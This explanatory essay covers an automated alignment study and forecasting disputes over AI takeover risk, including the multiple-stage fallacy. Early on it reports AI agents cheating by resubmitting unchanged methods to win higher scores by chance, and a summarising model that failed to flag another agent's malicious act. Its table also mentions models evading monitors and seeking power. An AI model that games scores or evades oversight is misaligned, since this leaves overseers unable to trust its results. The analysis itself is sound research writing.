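For each kind, five agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. It was not allowed to train the small model on answers from itself or any stronger model. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

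(new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 percent, for example, has closed a quarter of the gap. The researchers took the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one of them. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

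The agents' top method reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour on another benchmark they had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their results while the humans could not, and because the best of about 150 scored attempts will partly reflect luck.

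In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. But the early version had received some alignment training before the experiment, and the audit covered only the same ten kinds of misbehaviour.

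The researchers detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, and excluded those attempts from the results. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The study is good evidence that capable AI systems can reduce misbehaviour that people already know how to measure. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research also includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. They warn that AI systems could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that the next model is safe. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the research.

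Wijk and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. Using similar models to do the work and to check it creates a risk of common-cause failure, in which the same flaw affects both. Relying more on capable AI systems could therefore make misalignment harder to find, even while reducing the kinds that people can measure.

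### Direction and strength of the links

| Pair of stages | Direction | Strength of the evidence | Similar process in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and the incentive to deploy | Positive | Moderate: systems do more work at low cost, but nobody has measured how much incentives rise | Better medicine made Britain more willing to send people to West Africa |
| Capability and unrestricted deployment | Negative | Moderate: OpenAI added safeguards but still released Astra | None |
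| Speed of development and weak safeguards, with competition as a common cause | Probably positive | Weak: there is no comparison without competition, and safeguards against misuse improved | Rivalry over the Congo |
| Capability and power-seeking behaviour | Mixed | Moderate for more completed attacks in one simulation, weak for a general rise | A technological lead tempted states to use it |
| Deployment of many copies and capability | Positive | Moderate: one closely studied incident | Colonies supplied recruits for further conquests |
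| Capability and escaping detection | Positive | Weak: mostly tests that told models to evade monitors | None |
| Visible misalignment and further training or deployment | Negative | Strong that developers paused, weak that the effect lasted | Ethiopia armed itself against Italy |
| Capability and misalignment that people can measure | Negative | Moderate: tests on ten known kinds of misbehaviour, mostly in small models | None |
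| Capability and misalignment that people cannot measure | Unknown | Weak: mainly theoretical arguments | None |

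## The dispute over multiplying stages

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an outcome by listing the stages that lead to it, giving each a probability and multiplying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this nearly always gives too low a number, and in 2016 he named it the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site he helped to found, warns that the method can make almost any claim seem unlikely, including claims that turn out to be true.

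### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He thought Trump had to survive six stages: a free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop him. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying 50 percent across six stages gives about 1.6 percent.

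By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Two more at 50 percent would have left him with a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. Arbital accepts that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely erred in the probabilities he gave the later stages. A candidate who has won four times against expectations is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth stage should be well above 50 percent.

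Even forecasters who know this may not raise the later values enough. Arbital suggests that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising victory than when they see one.

Forecasters may also avoid probabilities close to 100 percent. The market price of 75 percent implied something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of surviving the convention. Someone who has read about overconfidence might hesitate to write 90 percent. This caution has a large effect when there are many stages. If ten stages each have a true probability of 95 percent, all ten happen 60 percent of the time, but a forecaster who never goes above 80 percent will get at most 11 percent. A sceptic who wants a lower estimate can get one by adding stages.

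A forecaster may also overlook a route that skips a stage. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he skipped the stage Silver called the endgame.

Others attribute Silver's error to assuming that the stages were independent. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), compares his method to calculating the chance of winning six coin tosses in a row, and Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* also blames him for ignoring dependence. Readers can't tell from his numbers whether he assumed independence or tried to condition each stage on the earlier ones and did it badly, because the product is the same either way. NECSI also points out that every candidate faces obstacles. If each of the 17 main Republican candidates had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added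 up to only 27 percent, although one of them was almost certain to be the nominee. Silver could reply that Trump's obstacles were unusually large.

Silver blamed himself for not using a statistical model. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, partly because the modern nomination system dates only from 1972 and offers few cases to learn from. By early January 2016 he had raised Trump's chance to 12 or 13 percent. Even if Trump had passed two stages by then, the four remaining stages, at 50 percent each, would have given him only a 6 percent chance, so Silver was no longer relying on his original numbers.

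During the 2012 campaign, Silver criticised experts for being too sure that another outsider, Herman Cain, would lose, and Cain dropped out a month later. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver thought he had "over-learned" from this when he judged Trump. He concluded that his early forecasts were overconfident, but added that it is hard to judge a probability forecast from a single event, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen about once in 50 times.

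### Defences of the method

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed. He also thought it unlikely that simulating a revived brain would cost too much, because a world that had passed the earlier stages would probably have very cheap computers.

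Kaufman had considered other routes to revival, but put the chance of the most plausible one, repairing the frozen body itself, below 0.1 percent. He granted that an early version of his estimate had too many categories for "other" problems, which together had a 75 percent chance of preventing revival, but he had since fixed this. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up.

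Kaufman defended the general method by pointing to businesses, which often estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step. This usually works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can measure each rate among the people who completed the previous step, so its data are already conditional. Its success is good evidence for the arithmetic, but much weaker evidence that people can guess conditional probabilities for events nobody has seen. Kaufman's stronger argument is that two alleged failures are too few to show whether the method usually helps.

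The chain rule is valid, so the multiplication itself can't be the fallacy. Yudkowsky's objection is psychological. He thinks people are so bad at choosing the probabilities that they should avoid the method, and he doesn't use it himself.

Carlsmith took the objection seriously when readers of his report raised it, but he did not think people should stop splitting claims up. Someone who judges a claim as a whole may not notice how many conditions must hold for it to be true. A vivid story of an AI system escaping and seizing power can seem likely until a reader asks whether anyone would deploy the system, whether it would want power and whether anyone could stop it.

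In his appendix, he tests whether the number of premises matters by using three instead of six. He assigns 65 percent to feasibility and 35 percent to alignment, then replaces the last three premises with a single 20 percent chance that misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe. The product is just under 5 percent, about the same as with six premises. He also reverses the premises so that each describes a way for humanity to avoid catastrophe, and gets about a 95 percent chance of avoiding it.

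This shows that Carlsmith's views were fairly consistent, but he already knew his original answer when he chose the new values. A better test would give each version to a separate group of people who had seen neither.

### Multiplying the conditions for survival

People can also make an outcome look too likely by listing many ways for it to happen. Suppose ten independent routes to a disaster each have a true probability of 1 percent. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is just under 10 percent. If a forecaster thinks 1 percent sounds overconfident and gives each route 5 percent, the estimate rises to about 40 percent. Writers often make this mistake without numbers, by saying there are many ways for things to go wrong and leaving readers to assume that one of them must be likely.

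The same reluctance to use extreme probabilities causes both errors, so a forecaster's choice of which outcome to split into necessary steps can bias the estimate. Splitting the disaster makes it look too unlikely, and splitting survival makes the disaster look too likely.

Soares and Lifland think Carlsmith split the wrong outcome into stages. In their reviews, they argue that it may be more natural to see survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Lifland compares this to a strategy board game, in which players often aim for a position from which they can expect to win. For AI, the leading developers might have agreed to slow down, and safe AI systems might be able to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous one. Lifland worries that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one AI system, or one group of systems, trying to take over. Readers may then forget that humanity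 has to stay safe from every developer that could build a dangerous system.

Suppose 20 developers can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 97 percent chance of preventing it from taking over. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 54 percent. This favours Lifland's argument, but developers copy one another's safety methods. If they all relied on one method that worked either for everyone or for no one, the chance that all 20 succeeded would be 97 percent.

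Carlsmith replied that the question of how humanity reaches a good future was too broad for his report, because it also covered misuse of obedient AI systems and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that those were outside its scope, but thought that even someone forecasting only obvious catastrophes had to consider which situations would be stable enough to prevent one. He recommended using both framings and reconciling the results. This is sensible, because the probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it have to add up to 100 percent, so if someone's two estimates add up to much more or less, at least one is wrong.

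### The exchange over Bentham's Bulldog's estimate

In 2026 critics applied the objection to a new estimate. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI system built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He thought five things might prevent this, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had failed.

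| What might prevent disaster | Probability | Futures still at risk out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 900 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 270 |
| More sophisticated methods solve alignment | 70% | 81 |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 32 |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 26 |

The result is a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, which he considered outrageously high. He argued that the authors' near-certainty was unjustified, since even if each of the five stages had a 90 percent chance of going wrong, disaster would be only 59 percent likely.

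He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had conditioned on the earlier failures. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump had passed the first three stages, he would very probably pass the rest. But he thought misaligned AI systems might still fail to kill everyone even if nobody had noticed a warning.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that calling the probabilities conditional did not make them conditional. His best evidence is that Bentham's Bulldog used the same reasons for optimism more than once. The third stage applies only if ordinary training has failed, yet Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for expecting success there included reinforcement learning and training in many different environments. Harms suggested merging the two stages into a single 91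 percent chance of solving alignment one way or another. That leaves the total unchanged but makes it easier to see how optimistic it is.

Harms had taken the second stage to be about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and he doubted that developers would rely on it to build a superintelligent system. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of Harms's essay, pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was using "RLHF" as shorthand for present methods in general. Harms conceded that much of his criticism of that stage might fail as a result. But the correction strengthens his complaint about double counting. If all methods roughly like today's have already failed by the third stage, fewer of the listed methods are left to succeed there.

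The effect could be large. If the chance of solving alignment by other means after ordinary training had failed was only 40 percent, the total would be 5.2 percent. If the chance of a successful shutdown was also only 30 percent, the total would rise to 9.1 percent. The 40 and 30 percent figures are invented but not extreme.

Harms considered the 60 percent estimate for a shutdown far too high. For a shutdown to happen, AI systems would have to do something frightening, people would have to notice, and enough of them would have to join together to stop the systems, win, and maintain a more or less permanent ban. He remarked that five steps at 80 percent each come to only about one in three, but this uses the method he was criticising. The five steps are probably linked, because a disaster terrible enough to unite governments would also be hard to miss and would make a lasting ban more popular.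 His stronger argument is that governments might respond by taking over the research and racing one another.

He also named routes that the five stages leave out. Someone might misuse an obedient system, one rogue system might defeat many safe ones, or humans might gradually lose control through economic competition. Bentham's Bulldog did not mean his 2.6 percent to cover every danger from AI. He had estimated some of these other risks separately, giving about an 8 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

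Harms also objected to taking the "outside view" at each stage, which here means choosing a moderate value because the future is hard to predict. He imagined someone giving humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. Together, these reassuring yearly estimates imply a 63 percent chance of extinction within the century. Splitting survival into stages this way produces the opposite error, making disaster look likely.

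Harms would use only two stages. First, people might not build superintelligent AI, perhaps because a near miss scared them. Second, if they did build it, things might still be fine. Regrouping Bentham's Bulldog's probabilities this way gives an 85 percent chance that people build it and don't ban it after a near miss, and a 3 percent chance of disaster if they do. The product is still 2.6 percent. But Bentham's Bulldog would have to defend a 97 percent chance that superintelligent AI turns out fine if nobody stops it, which is harder than defending five moderate probabilities.

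Neither that difficulty nor naming a fallacy shows that 97 percent is wrong. The two writers disagree about the evidence. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current training methods mostly produce friendly models, while Harms thinks the models look friendly only because they are too weak to do much damage.

### A forecast from 1870

The partition of Africa can show how much each of these errors might matter. A forecaster in 1870 might ask whether European powers would have recognised one another's claims to more than half of Africa's land by 1900, even if they had not yet occupied it. The forecaster would know that quinine and steamers had made the interior less deadly, but also that a British parliamentary committee had advised against expansion in 1865.

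All the values in this table are invented. For the middle column, the forecaster judges each stage separately, and for the last column, judges each stage assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. The two columns are consistent, so one person could believe both.

| Stage | Judged separately | Given the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans can send expeditions inland at an acceptable cost | 50% | 50% |
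| A government or private adventurer claims a large territory there | 35% | 60% |
| Several governments make large claims of their own | 30% | 90% |
| The governments settle their claims without fighting one another | 70% | 60% |
| African resistance is too weak to make them give up | 40% | 90% |
| **All five** | **1.5%** | **14.6%** |

Conditioning makes the result ten times higher. The third stage has the largest effect, because governments that would otherwise ignore the interior may join in once a rival has claimed part of it. African states are also less likely to hold out if expeditions are affordable and several powers are advancing at once. The fourth value falls, since more claims give the powers more to fight about.

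The other two errors matter much less here. The 60 percent at the second stage includes 10 percentage points for cases in which a private adventurer moves first, as Leopold II and Brazza later did. A forecaster who considered only governments would use 50 percent.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| Leaving out private adventurers | 12.2% |
| Never going above 80% | 11.5% |
| Judging every stage separately | 1.5% |

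With these inputs, failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones is by far the worst mistake, though the ranking could change in another forecast. Only two of the conditional values here are above 80 percent, so capping values at 80 percent changes the result little, but it would change it far more in an argument with ten nearly certain stages.

The gap would have become obvious once the partition began. By November 1882, when the French parliament ratified Brazza's treaties, the first two stages had arguably happened. Multiplying the last three values in the middle column gives an 8 percent chance that the remaining stages would follow, while the last column gives 49 percent. That difference resembles the one between Silver's numbers and the market price in March 2016.

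Even under the better forecast, partition probably doesn't happen. That doesn't make it a bad forecast for 1870, since Britain had little interest in expansion and few people could have foreseen what Leopold would do. The partition is about ten times more likely under the higher total than under the lower one, which would be useful evidence for the higher total if someone had really written both down in 1870. But it isn't evidence for values invented today, because anyone choosing them already knows what happened.

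Hindsight affects the choice of stages as well as their probabilities. It is easy to include private adventurers after reading about Leopold, and to give rival claims a 90 percent chance after reading about the Congo. A forecaster in 1870 might instead have expected other governments to stand aside and let a rival waste its money, or listed stages that turned out not to matter. The exercise therefore shows how large the error from ignoring dependence could have been, but not how large it was for forecasters at the time.

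Choosing an event that happened also makes the higher forecast look better than it might be. Silver warned that commentators could overcorrect after Trump and give the next candidate like him too much of a chance. In the late 1890s, with most of Africa divided, many Europeans expected the powers to partition China next. The powers had steamships and modern guns and were competing for Chinese ports and railway rights. A forecaster who had learned from Africa to assign rival claims a probability of 90 percent would have been too confident, because China lost territory but was never partitioned.
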